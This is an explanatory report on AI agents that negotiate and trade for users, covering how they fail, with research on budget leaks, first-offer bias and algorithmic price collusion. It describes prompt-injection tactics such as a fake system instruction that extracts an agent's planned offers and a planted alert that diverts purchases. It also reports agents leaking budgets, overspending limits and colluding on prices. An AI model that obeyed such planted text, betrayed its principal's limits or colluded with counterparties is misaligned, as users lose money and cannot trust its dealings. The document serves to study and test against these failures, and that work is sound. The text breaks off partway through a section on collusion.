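# AI agents that negotiate and trade for users: collusion, compromise and the review of their deals

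## What an agent that deals for someone does, and how it can fail them

An AI agent that negotiates or trades for a user is a program that searches for goods or services and exchanges messages with the other side to try to agree on a price and terms. It is built around a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. The company that runs the agent connects the model to tools such as a mailbox, a phone line, a web browser or a payment card. Trading software is decades old, but the older programs follow fixed rules. A newer agent can haggle in plain English with a car dealer, who can try to persuade it in turn.

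### The parties and the stages of a deal

The principal, or user, is the person or firm the agent deals for. The deployer is the company that offers and runs the agent, and the model developer trains the language model it runs on. The counterparty is the other side in the deal, which may be a person, a firm or that firm's own agent. One company can be both deployer and developer, as Meta is with its assistant Muse, but the two are often different companies. Smith (2025) reported in *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* that CarEdge, an American car-buying service, built its negotiating agent on existing language models and added its own pricing data.

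Most AI assistants deal with one human, so helping whoever is speaking is the right rule. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, point out that this rule is wrong for an agent with two conversations open, one with the principal who briefs it and one with a counterparty who wants something else and never sees the briefing. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that disputes bills by phone.) *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists dealing with several parties among the known weaknesses of current models, which developers typically train for one user and one context and which do not reliably keep apart what they learn from different parties.

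A deal has six stages. Suppose a user wants a particular used car and will pay up to $10,000 for it.

At the instruction stage, the user tells the agent what she wants and gives her reservation price, the worst price she would accept. During the search, the agent reads listings and contacts dealers. During bargaining, the two sides exchange offers and arguments. At commitment, someone accepts terms for the user, and payment follows. The aftermath includes delivery, defects, refunds, disputes and any remaining records.

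CarEdge's AI agent searches for a car and bargains over the price, but leaves the buyer to commit to the deal and pay. According to KGTV's *AI car-buying service CarEdge helps shoppers save money, skip dealership pressure*, the buyer enters the car they want and a target price on a website, the agent writes to dealers, and a dashboard shows the buyer the conversations and prices. When an offer meets the criteria, the agent notifies the buyer, who completes the paperwork with the dealership.

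When both sides are software, the later stages can look quite different. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such agents, describes a protocol on the blockchain platform Virtuals. Two agents agree on terms and sign a proof of agreement. An escrow account holds the money, and the seller is paid only after a separate evaluator agent checks that the seller delivered. The evaluator lets agents trade things whose quality is a matter of judgement, but it is also one more party that an attacker can corrupt.

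Mao and colleagues also grade agents by autonomy. At Level 0 the agent only advises. At Level 1 it carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction, and people handle the exceptions. At Level 2 it transacts within set policies under periodic review. At Level 3 people set only the goals and broad constraints. CarEdge's agent fits none of these levels well, because it can bargain for days without approval but leaves the signing to the buyer. For consumer products, grading the agent's autonomy at each stage of a deal is more useful.

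### What is on sale in late 2026, and what is still a test

CarEdge launched its negotiator on 17 July 2025 and now charges $49.99 per car search, which it calls a beta price. It counted over 2,000 paying customers in September 2025 and about 2,500 users in March 2026. If the two counts measure the same thing, the business is small and growing slowly. A competitor, CarDeal GPT, opened on 6 June 2026 and takes three percent of the savings it achieves, according to a press release from its maker, Coalescent Labs (2026). Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 as a general assistant that can also negotiate deals for its users.

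The claims about savings deserve some caution. CarEdge's chief executive put the average saving at over $1,000 per user in 2025 and a little over $1,500 per transaction in 2026, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked either figure. In one deal that CarEdge cites, the agent brought the price of a Toyota RAV4 down from the dealer's first quote of $37,356 to $35,600. Most people who haggle at all do better than the first quote, so a more useful comparison is with what similar buyers pay when they bargain for themselves.

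Agents that bargain with each other and bind their users are still mostly experimental. MPost's *AI Vs AI In The Marketplace* describes an office experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let agents trade its employees' belongings. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), from the IT services firm Cognizant, demonstrates a system in which ordinary code determines the binding price instead of the language models. Its author argues that agents able to complete transactions are not yet practical, partly because people do not trust them to negotiate binding prices. That is too strong for plain purchases, since Muse can already check out at a shop once the user approves, but it seems about right for binding agreements that two agents reach between themselves. A report by the UK's digital regulators, summarised in Lewis Silkin's *Digital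 Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

### Four ways to end up paying 9,600

In the used car example, the buyer would pay up to 10,000, and the dealer would accept as little as 8,000, which is the dealer's reservation price. The 2,000 difference is the surplus, which they divide by bargaining. An even split gives a price of 9,000.

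The midpoint also has some theory behind it. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in game theory, picks the price *p* that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

(10,000 − *p*) × (*p* − 8,000)

With equal bargaining power, and with each dollar worth the same to both sides, the product peaks at *p* = 9,000, where each side gains 1,000. Cognizant's demonstration sets prices by this rule, but if the catalogue price is below the buyer's limit, its code first lowers the limit to that price. If the dealer had listed the car at 9,500, the same buyer and seller would settle at 8,750. The 9,000 benchmark therefore depends on the rule chosen, and nobody is entitled to it. A dealer with another buyer waiting can reasonably hold out for more.

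Now suppose the user pays 9,600. She still gains 400 over not buying, but the dealer gets 1,600 of the 2,000 total gain. Four things could explain this, one of which comes in two forms.

The first way an agent can fail its user is by being the weaker bargainer. A car dealer asks for the user's top price and the agent reveals it, or the dealer invents a deadline and the agent gives in. In Li and Shi's example, the user is a seller who asks 15,000 for a car and tells her agent to keep her minimum of 12,000 secret. The buyer uses tactics that any human haggler might use. He asks for the lowest price, and the agent names 12,000. He then offers 11,500, take it or leave it, and the agent accepts and adds that the seller seems motivated. Li and Shi trace this behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to defer to whoever is speaking, which models pick up when developers train them on human approval.

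An agent can also be compromised, meaning that an outsider's input makes it act against its principal without the agent coordinating with anyone. The usual method is prompt injection, in which someone places text in a message or page and the agent takes it as an instruction. For example, the dealer's reply might contain a line telling the buyer's software that the user has already approved 9,600. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) explains the danger with what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A car-buying agent has all three by design, because it knows the user's limit, reads mail from strangers and writes back.

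Weak bargaining and compromise are hard to separate cleanly, because pressure from a dealer is also outside input. A workable distinction is that a weak bargainer responds badly to a bargaining move, while a compromised agent mistakes the other side's words for its user's orders. Some messages will contain both a bargaining move and words that an agent could mistake for orders.

Collusion comes in two forms. In the first, collusion among competitors, the user's own agent may not be at fault. Suppose three dealers stock equivalent cars and each would accept 8,000, but their pricing agents all hold at 9,600. Competition would have pushed the price towards 8,000, so the user could lose far more than the 600 between her price and the even split. The dealers need not have agreed on anything. In a simulation in *Position* (2026), rival pricing agents instructed only to maximise profit ended up,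 over 300 rounds, charging more than the level at which sellers settle when each sets its best price against the others. A simulated market is simpler than a real one, but the result shows that pricing agents can collude without being told to.

When the user's own agent colludes with the counterparty, it coordinates with the other side at her expense. Her agent might tell the dealer's agent her limit to speed things up, and the two might settle quickly on 9,600 because both score well for closing deals. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines collusion as covert or coordinated cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society, which is broad enough to cover both forms. It also warns that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an agent in the traditional sense. In practice, an investigator therefore has to look for coordinated conduct and its effects.

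The last failure is steering, in which the deployer's own interest shapes which deals the agent looks for and when it stops looking. If the dealer pays the deployer a commission of, for example, 300 on each sale, the agent might put this dealer at the top of its list, or accept 9,600 without trying a second dealer who would have sold an identical car for 9,000. This can happen even if the agent bargains well and no one has hacked it.

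Each of these explanations can produce a price of 9,600, which gives the dealer 1,600 of the 2,000 surplus, or 80%, so the price alone isn't enough to tell which is correct. It also isn't enough to establish that anything went wrong. If another customer had already offered the dealer 9,300, the dealer's real minimum would be 9,300 and an even split would be 9,650, so at 9,600 the agent did slightly better than even. A price of 9,000 wouldn't prove good service either if an agent without a commission to earn would have found the same car for 8,500. Outside a demonstration like Cognizant's, hardly anyone sees both reservation prices.

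Telling the causes apart takes evidence from beyond the single deal, and each cause calls for its own remedy.

| Why the user paid 9,600 | Evidence that would point to it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker bargainer | The agent does worse than other agents against many unrelated sellers | A better model or better instructions; keeping the user's limit out of the conversation |
| Compromise | The bad result disappears when a tester removes one message or page | Stopping outside text from acting as an instruction; hard limits on what the agent can accept |
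| Collusion among competitors | Prices are high for every buyer, including people who haggle for themselves | Competition enforcement against the sellers; a search that reaches sellers outside the group |
| Collusion with the counterparty | Losses appear with some counterparties' agents and not with comparable others | Separating the two agents; closing any private channel between them |
| Steering | Losses rise where the deployer earns more | Disclosing or banning the payment; a check by someone the deployer does not control |

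The wrong remedy can make things worse. If a user blames weak bargaining for losses caused by a commission and pays for a stronger model, the losses will continue, and the user may trust the agent more. Causes can also combine. For example, if an agent reveals its user's limit to anyone who asks, the user loses more from every other failure.

### How this differs from hiring a human broker

People have long paid others to haggle for them, and some of these problems already existed with human brokers. Chase, the American bank, tells car buyers that a broker may work for the buyer, the dealership or both, and may take a commission from certain sellers. Such commissions can lead a broker to steer buyers toward those sellers. CarEdge sells both kinds of help, a human expert for $999 and software for $49.99, and its own comparison of the two is a useful guide to what changes when software does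 the haggling.

CarEdge says the agent contacts dealers within minutes, at any hour, while the human expert takes 24 to 48 hours to give a first update. The expert never commits to an offer without the client's approval, but with the software that approval is optional during the bargaining, and an autopilot mode can run the exchange until the buyer is ready. This saves the buyer a lot of tedium, but the buyer may not see a mistake until the agent has sent it to a dozen dealers.

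CarEdge creates a separate instance of its agent for each user, but all the instances share the same design. A human broker who falls for a bluff costs one client money, but a sentence that works on one copy of the agent will probably work on the rest, and dealers talk to each other. The dealer's agent may even run on the same underlying model as the buyer's. Copying also helps investigators, because a tester can rerun an agent's negotiation with one thing changed and compare the results, which isn't possible with a human broker's phone call.

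The company that runs an agent may also serve the other side of the deal. CarEdge bargains for buyers and also offers dealers a network that connects them with its buyers. It says that it takes no commissions or kickbacks and that dealers cannot buy the grade they need to join. The arrangement is therefore a reason to check, not evidence of wrongdoing. Other companies start from the seller's side. Impel (2026) announced that its AI agents would guide shoppers on the car marketplace TrueCar, which has 11,500 participating dealers, while "optimizing sales for participating dealers". A human broker can also serve both sides, but cannot take part in thousands of deals at once and collect the data from all of them. CarEdge's agents have gathered more than 40,000 price quotes, which the company uses to grade over 4,600 dealerships, according to Auto Remarketing's *CarEdge introduces Transparency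 Index to grade dealerships' pricing practices*.

Those quotes exist because the agent works in writing. In principle, an AI agent leaves a complete log of every offer, message and page it read, while a human broker leaves only some emails and what they remember. Stewart Gloster and colleagues nonetheless argue that delegation makes dealings more opaque and harder to audit afterwards. Both can be true, because the deployer usually holds the log and may show the user only part of it. A transcript also records what the agent wrote but not why, so if the agent never contacted a dealer because of a commission, the conversation may contain no trace of that.

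Finally, a human broker has a wage, a reputation and in some places a licence to lose. The agent has none of these, so any penalty or reward has to reach the deployer, and it matters how the deployer is paid. Suppose the dealer lists the car at 10,400. A deployer on a flat fee earns the same whether the user pays 9,600 or 9,000. A deployer that takes three percent of the savings against the list price earns 24 at the higher price and 42 at the lower, so saving the user another 600 earns it only 18 more. A commission of 300 from the dealer would far outweigh that.

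## Testing whether the other side can outbargain or hijack the agent

An agent can lose most of the surplus to an honest stranger, even without a commission or secret arrangement. In the used car example, the user would pay up to 10,000 and the dealer would accept as little as 8,000. Once the dealer learns the user's limit, the agent will struggle to get an even split of the 2,000 between them.

A small calculation shows what the limit is worth to the dealer. Suppose he can name one final price, *p*, and knows only that the user's limit lies between 8,000 and 10,000, with every value equally likely. The chance that she accepts is (10,000 − *p*) / 2,000, so his expected profit is

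(*p* − 8,000) × (10,000 − *p*) / 2,000

This peaks at *p* = 9,000. A higher price would earn him more from a buyer who accepted it, but too many buyers would refuse. Once the agent tells him that the user's limit is 10,000, he no longer runs that risk, and his best offer is just under 10,000. The leak costs the user nearly 1,000, almost everything she stood to gain. Most dealers have less power than this because buyers can try elsewhere, so a leak will usually push the price towards 10,000 but not all the way.

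### Leaked budgets, early acceptance and broken limits

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents make this kind of mistake. The researchers collected 100 real products (vehicles, electronics and homes) with their retail prices, and had a language model estimate each one's wholesale cost. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Qwen family then bargained over 50 of these products, chosen at random. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the budget. The researchers ran each negotiation at five budgets, from 20% above retail down to 20% below wholesale, where the buyer's agent ought to give up.

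The buyer's agent had instructions to get the lowest possible price and not to reveal its budget "unless necessary". Many agents readily revealed it when the seller asked. Sellers then made offers close to the budget, and when the budget was above the retail price, some agents paid more than retail, even though they had known the retail price from the start. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this, but all the other models did it to some degree. The wording may be partly to blame, since "unless necessary" leaves the agent to decide whether a seller's question makes disclosure necessary.

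An agent can also lose money without revealing anything. With a budget at or above retail, agents tended to accept as soon as the seller's price fell below the budget. In the car example, the dealer opens at 9,800 and the agent stops haggling because the price is under its budget of 10,000. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the most and least favourable budgets, and agents with tighter budgets got bigger discounts. Some of that gap may arise because an agent that obeys a budget below retail can only buy at a discount. But that doesn't explain why agents stop bargaining when they have plenty of room to continue.

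Some agents went over budget, at rates ranging from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so the users with the least money ran the greatest risk. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an account of the same research, describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically sells for $1,000 and whose agent committed him to paying $900.

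o3 was the strongest bargainer overall, but it exceeded its budget 2.73% of the time, more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. A model that gets good prices may not reliably obey a limit, so a deployer that tests only for price could choose the wrong model. Weaker models sometimes kept haggling until the 30-round cutoff, long after the seller had named a firm minimum. This wastes computing time and, in a real market, might make the user miss the chance to buy another car.

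These models date from 2023 to 2025, and the researchers deliberately did little to tune the prompts, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how an agent on sale in late 2026 would perform. Testers can still use the list of mistakes to decide what to look for.

### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, for studying how agents choose among sellers. Customers' agents look for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor that offers particular items and amenities. They search a directory, write to the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A purchase that lacks anything the customer asked for is worth nothing to them. Otherwise, the customer gains the value of the order, which the researchers set at twice the average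 price, minus the price paid.

Every model strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive. Agents chose it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third, and the researchers estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 shopped for contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

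How much this hurts the customer depends on what the later proposals contain. If all three are equally good, buying from whoever answers first is sensible and saves time. The researchers found better evidence of harm when they lengthened the list of search results from three businesses to one hundred. The customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not get better results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to talk to unsuitable businesses and accept their poor proposals because they arrive early.

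When the researchers instead gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. These agents could choose well from a short, good list, which suggests that a car-buying service could use ordinary code to hold back dealers' offers until a deadline and then show them to the model side by side. Otherwise, a dealer whose software quotes 9,600 within two seconds may beat one who quotes 9,000 later that day.

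### Planted instructions as a bargaining tactic

The sellers so far have used no tactic more aggressive than a direct question or a quick reply. But an agent reads whatever the other side sends, and some of that text may be an attempt to take control of the agent.

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, saw this happen in a competition with 278 entrants from more than 40 countries. The entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which the organisers set against each other in 180,098 negotiations. The final round covered the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The organisers scored each agent on the value it won for itself, the total value the two sides created, the impression it left on the other agent, and how quickly it finished.

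MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes Inject+Voss, one of the most successful agents at winning value for itself. The agent sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction, asking it to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. It promised that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible", but it could see them because they arrived in the same conversation. Whenever the counterpart then proposed terms worse for Inject+Voss than those it had already admitted it would accept, the agent replied "How am I supposed to do that?", a line borrowed from the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

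A car dealer could also ask the buyer's agent to list its planned offers. If the agent answers 8,500, 9,200 and 10,000, the dealer knows the user's limit before the haggling starts. A human buyer would probably refuse, but a language model may comply.

In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being 'Most Valuable'*, Pungas explains that his agent, Inject+Voss, exploited a general weakness of unprotected models. Cruder methods, such as asking an opponent to repeat its offers or slowly proposing worse terms, often revealed its limits too. Pungas works for Pactum, which sells negotiating software and so has an interest in making unprotected models look unsafe, but the competition's results support his main point. His agent's methods also put it in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, though a dealer may not care about that in a single car purchase.

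Planted text can also determine which seller an agent chooses. Bansal and colleagues tested five kinds of manipulation in business descriptions: fake awards, invented customer reviews, scare stories about competitors, and two strengths of prompt injection. The milder injection told customers' agents that they must always choose the manipulator's restaurant. The stronger one posed as an emergency alert and claimed that one rival had closed after an E. coli outbreak and that the FBI was investigating the others. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, the injections often diverted every payment to the manipulator, and the other three kinds of manipulation also worked to some extent. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted manipulation, though the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the five.

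Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two models that, in some conditions, always bought from whoever answered first. Its user could therefore have overpaid, even though the model would have scored very well on a test of security alone.

### Whether it pays to be ruthless

Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model rate each set of instructions entered in the competition for warmth and dominance, and found that warmer agents did better on average. These agents won more for themselves and created more value with the other side. Many entrants had assumed that a hard, cold agent would do best against other machines. An agent called The Art of the Deal, whose author told it to use "ruthless tactics", did badly because its counterparts kept walking away.

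Warm agents had the advantage because they reached more deals. In the deals that closed, they earned fewer points than colder agents in the rental and job negotiations, while dominant agents got better terms. A buyer who can write to five other dealers loses little when one negotiation breaks down and might reasonably prefer the tougher agent, but a tenant who wants one particular flat has more to lose. The study's senior author, Jared Curhan, adds in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

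The entrants also chose their own styles, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. The overall winner, NegoMate, owed a lot to preparation. Before each negotiation, it was instructed to work through its goals, priorities and walk-away point, and to keep this reasoning from the other side. Another successful agent, Therapist 2.0, was warm but not generous. It was instructed to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value".

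### What a stronger model is worth

Deployers can improve an agent's instructions or pay for a better model. To estimate how much the weaker side loses, Zhu and colleagues used 39 cases in which every pairing they compared had reached a deal. Their baseline was DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger bargainers, playing both sides.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average price compared with the baseline |
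|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.09% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.10% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 14.13% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 6.94% lower |

A weak agent cost sellers much more than it cost buyers. Even so, a 2% loss on a 9,000 car is 180, more than three times what CarEdge charges for a search. The average payment in these cases was about $1.4 million, so expensive property must dominate the percentages, and an agent buying a phone might do better or worse.

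Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the question with real belongings in a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then traded over the office messaging system without consulting anyone. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

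The company ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Anthropic compared how the same person fared with each model and estimated that Opus closed about two more deals. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are roughly 12% to 13% of the mean price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

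That gap is far larger than the 2% Zhu and colleagues found for buyers. One likely reason is that their buyers all knew the retail price, while something like a colleague's broken bicycle has no known going rate. The models and the goods also differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The participants barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in three.

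Some participants had asked for hard bargaining and others for friendliness. After Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Instructions mattered a great deal in the MIT competition, perhaps because entrants spent days refining detailed strategies. Anthropic's employees only mentioned a preferred style in an interview of less than ten minutes. With only 69 people in Anthropic's experiment, a moderate effect could also have gone undetected.

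Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, reached a similar conclusion. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something better. Anthropic then re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

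An agent that bargains well can still lose value for its user if it doesn't know what the user wants. In the book market, each participant ranked ten books, and their agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

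In both projects, Anthropic studied its own models with its own staff as participants. It chose the tasks and published the results, and its staff may be unusually comfortable with letting an AI act for them. Anthropic also has an interest in the finding that a more expensive model gets better deals, although it reported that users couldn't tell the difference. The participants were dealing with colleagues, who have less reason to exploit an agent than a car dealer does.

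### A test to run before release

Deployers can combine these experiments into a test of their own agent, and repeat it every time they change the model or the instructions. The tester writes mock deals and sets both reservation prices, which makes it possible to score something that nobody can see in a real deal. If the agent buys the car at price *p*, it has won this share of the surplus:

(10,000 − *p*) / 2,000

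That comes to 50% at a price of 9,000 and 20% at 9,600. The tester then changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | What to record | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| The stated budget: 10,000, 12,000, then 15,000 | The price, and any mention of the budget to the dealer | The price rises with the budget |
| A budget of 7,500, below the dealer's minimum | Whether the agent buys, and how long it haggles | A purchase, or haggling that never ends |
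| The agent's model | Share of surplus, deals closed, limits broken | A model of similar cost does clearly better |
| The dealer's model | The same | The agent's share collapses against a stronger dealer |
| The order of offers, with the best one last | Which offer the agent takes | It buys before the best offer arrives |
| One planted sentence in a listing or message | The price and disclosures, with and without the sentence | Any change in the user's disfavour |

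In the budget test, every budget should be comfortably above the price of the car, so that the limit does not force the price down. If the agent still pays more when its budget is higher, the tester reads its messages to find out why. The agent may have stated its budget or hinted at it ("there is some flexibility"). In that case, the deployer can withhold the real limit from the model and use ordinary code to check the final price. If the agent revealed nothing, it is probably settling too early, and a separate, lower target price may help.

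Testers should put the most effort into the hostile dealer. He should ask for the budget outright, invent deadlines, claim that replies are private, imitate system notices and keep repeating questions the agent has already declined to answer. A fixed list of attacks soon becomes too easy, because developers can train an agent to recognise those exact sentences while it remains vulnerable to others. It is better to pay someone to beat the agent and let them adapt their attacks. The test should also include some human hagglers. Zhu et al. and Vaccaro et al. studied only negotiations between AI agents, but CarEdge's agent writes to dealerships where a person may well answer.

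Testing whether an agent breaks its spending limit takes many runs. If an agent exceeds its budget in 2% of deals, a tester who tries 50 deals has a 36% chance of seeing no breach. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Claiming a rate under 1% therefore takes about 300 clean runs, and even a 1% rate would mean many over-budget purchases at a company with thousands of customers. This is a good reason to enforce spending limits in code and not rely on the model to follow them.

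Results also depend on how the tester counts deals. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the two sides had reached a deal and at what price, and the judge's errors could distort rates as small as 0.36%. A tester can avoid this by making the agents commit through a form that software can read. The average gain should include failed negotiations. Suppose users will pay up to 10,000, and one agent closes 90% of its deals at 9,400 while another closes half of its deals at 9,000. The first agent gains its users 540 per attempt and the second gains them 500, even though the second gets a lower price. If users can easily go to another dealer after a failure, the tester should add what they would gain there, which may reverse the order.

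Finally, an agent that negotiates perfectly can still buy the wrong car if it misjudges what its user wants. To check for this, the tester should have some real users rank a few cars, then compare their rankings with the agent's.

Passing all these tests shows only that the agent coped with these particular opponents. An auditor can later use the same method, changing one thing and holding everything else constant, to help examine deals that have already closed.

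### Whether a capability gap wrongs anyone

Suppose two users want the same kind of car and each will pay up to 10,000. One has an agent with a stronger model and pays 9,000, and the other pays 9,200. The dealer doesn't seem to have wronged the second user, since he bargained honestly and she is still 800 better off than if she hadn't bought the car. People have always differed in how well they haggle, and hardly anyone thinks a good haggler owes the other side a refund.

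Zhu and colleagues worry that if ordinary consumers rely on small models that run on their own devices, while large merchants use powerful models in data centres, small losses will add up across many deals and fall mostly on consumers. This is a serious concern about how a society distributes good agents, but it doesn't make any single sale unfair. Whether a gap in ability could ever justify reopening a deal is a separate question, and an honest dealer would have a strong case against reopening one.

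Selling everyone a stronger agent would only partly help. When two sides are dividing a fixed surplus, one agent can gain by bargaining harder only at the other's expense. If the buyer and the dealer both upgrade, the price may end up roughly where it began, with both paying more to the companies that supply the models.

The dealer's position is different if he planted an instruction. A better model might have ignored his fake system notice, but that doesn't excuse him, because he obtained the user's limit by deception.

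The deployer can also wrong its user, even if the dealer behaves perfectly. The deployer can test its agent against strong opponents, which the user can't do. If those tests show that the agent regularly reveals users' budgets or loses to the software that dealers use, and the deployer still advertises it as an expert negotiator, the deployer is knowingly selling something worse than it described.

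Project Deal suggests that users might never find out that their agent got them a worse deal. If people can't tell a good deal from a mediocre one, satisfaction scores and complaints are almost useless as evidence of how well an agent bargains. A deployer could switch to a cheaper model, cost its users 2% on every purchase, and keep its five-star reviews. It wouldn't necessarily lose customers to competitors either, because customers choose based on what they can see, such as speed, a pleasant manner, or a large saving on the dealer's first quote.

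Publishing results from a shared set of mock deals, with the same opponents for every company's agent, would give users better evidence for judging agents. Someone independent would have to keep changing the deals, or developers would tune their agents to the test. The case for making such a test compulsory is weaker for now, since the evidence that users don't notice their losses comes from a few dozen people at one AI company, trading mostly inexpensive things. Someone spending 9,600 on a car will probably look up what similar cars sell for. Unnoticed losses are likely to be worst where there is no such price to look up, as with a repair, a one-off service or a broken bicycle.

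## Checking for collusion among agents that should compete

A buyer's agent can pass every test in the previous section and still overpay. Much of its bargaining power comes from being able to buy elsewhere, which helps little if every other dealer's agent holds the same high price. The dealer can then refuse to lower the price, and the transcript will look like a competent negotiation that went badly for the buyer.

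### Why a seller might pass up an easy sale

Suppose two dealers stock the same car, which costs each of them 8,000. Two buyers arrive each month, each willing to pay up to 10,000. If both dealers charge 10,000 and take turns serving the buyers, each earns 2,000 a month. Either dealer could charge 9,990 instead, sell both cars and earn almost 4,000. But the other dealer would notice the missing sale and cut its own price, and if the two end up selling at cost, neither earns anything.

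Each dealer therefore weighs one good month against what it would lose later. Let *C* be a dealer's monthly profit while the high price holds, *D* its profit in the month when it undercuts, and *P* its monthly profit once the other dealer retaliates. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar earned next month. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower for a dealer who is impatient or might go out of business. If the retaliation lasts forever, which game theorists call a grim trigger strategy, the two choices are worth:

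Holding the price: *C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* + … = *C* / (1 − δ)

Undercutting: *D* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + … = *D* + δ*P* / (1 − δ)

Holding the price is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives *C* ≥ (1 − δ)*D* + δ*P*, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *P*)

For the two dealers, the threshold is (4,000 − 2,000) / (4,000 − 0), or 0.5. With five dealers and five buyers a month, each dealer still earns 2,000 by holding the price, but one who undercuts the other four can earn almost 10,000, so the threshold rises to (10,000 − 2,000) / (10,000 − 0), or 0.8. More sellers make collusion harder because each gives up more by not undercutting.

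The dealers can do this without talking if each sees what the other charges and expects a price cut to provoke another. Economists call this tacit collusion, to distinguish it from a cartel, whose members agree on prices.

Firms that plan to stay in business meet the condition easily. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the monthly discount factor is about 0.992, which is enough to sustain collusion among a hundred dealers. In real markets, a hundred sellers rarely collude, because they also have to settle on the same high price, notice when someone cheats and believe that the others will respond. Software can make all of this easier. It can check competitors' prices every few minutes and respond to a price cut the same day, so a seller that cheats gains a few hours of extra sales instead of a month.

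### Measuring how far profits have risen

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that pricing software could learn this behaviour without anyone programming it in. Their sellers used Q-learning, an older technique in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how well each one pays. To measure the result, the researchers used a profit-gain index:

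(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn as much as a single owner of all the firms. In the car example, dealers who sell at 9,600 make 1,600 per car. They would make 0 under full competition, and a monopolist would make 2,000, so the index is 0.8. Calvano and colleagues found an average index of about 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. The programs had learned to punish a price cut for several periods and then gradually return to high prices.

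It was reasonable to doubt that this would happen outside a simulation, because the programs needed very long training before they priced well, and a competitor who understood them could exploit them. A language model doesn't need that training, so a small shop could start using one to set its prices right away.

### Language models that avoid price wars

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the same kind of simulated market. Two GPT-4 agents each set a price in each of 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices but only its own sales and profits, and the two could not communicate. They were instructed to maximise the user's long-run profit, but nobody told them how demand worked or that the competitor was a machine.

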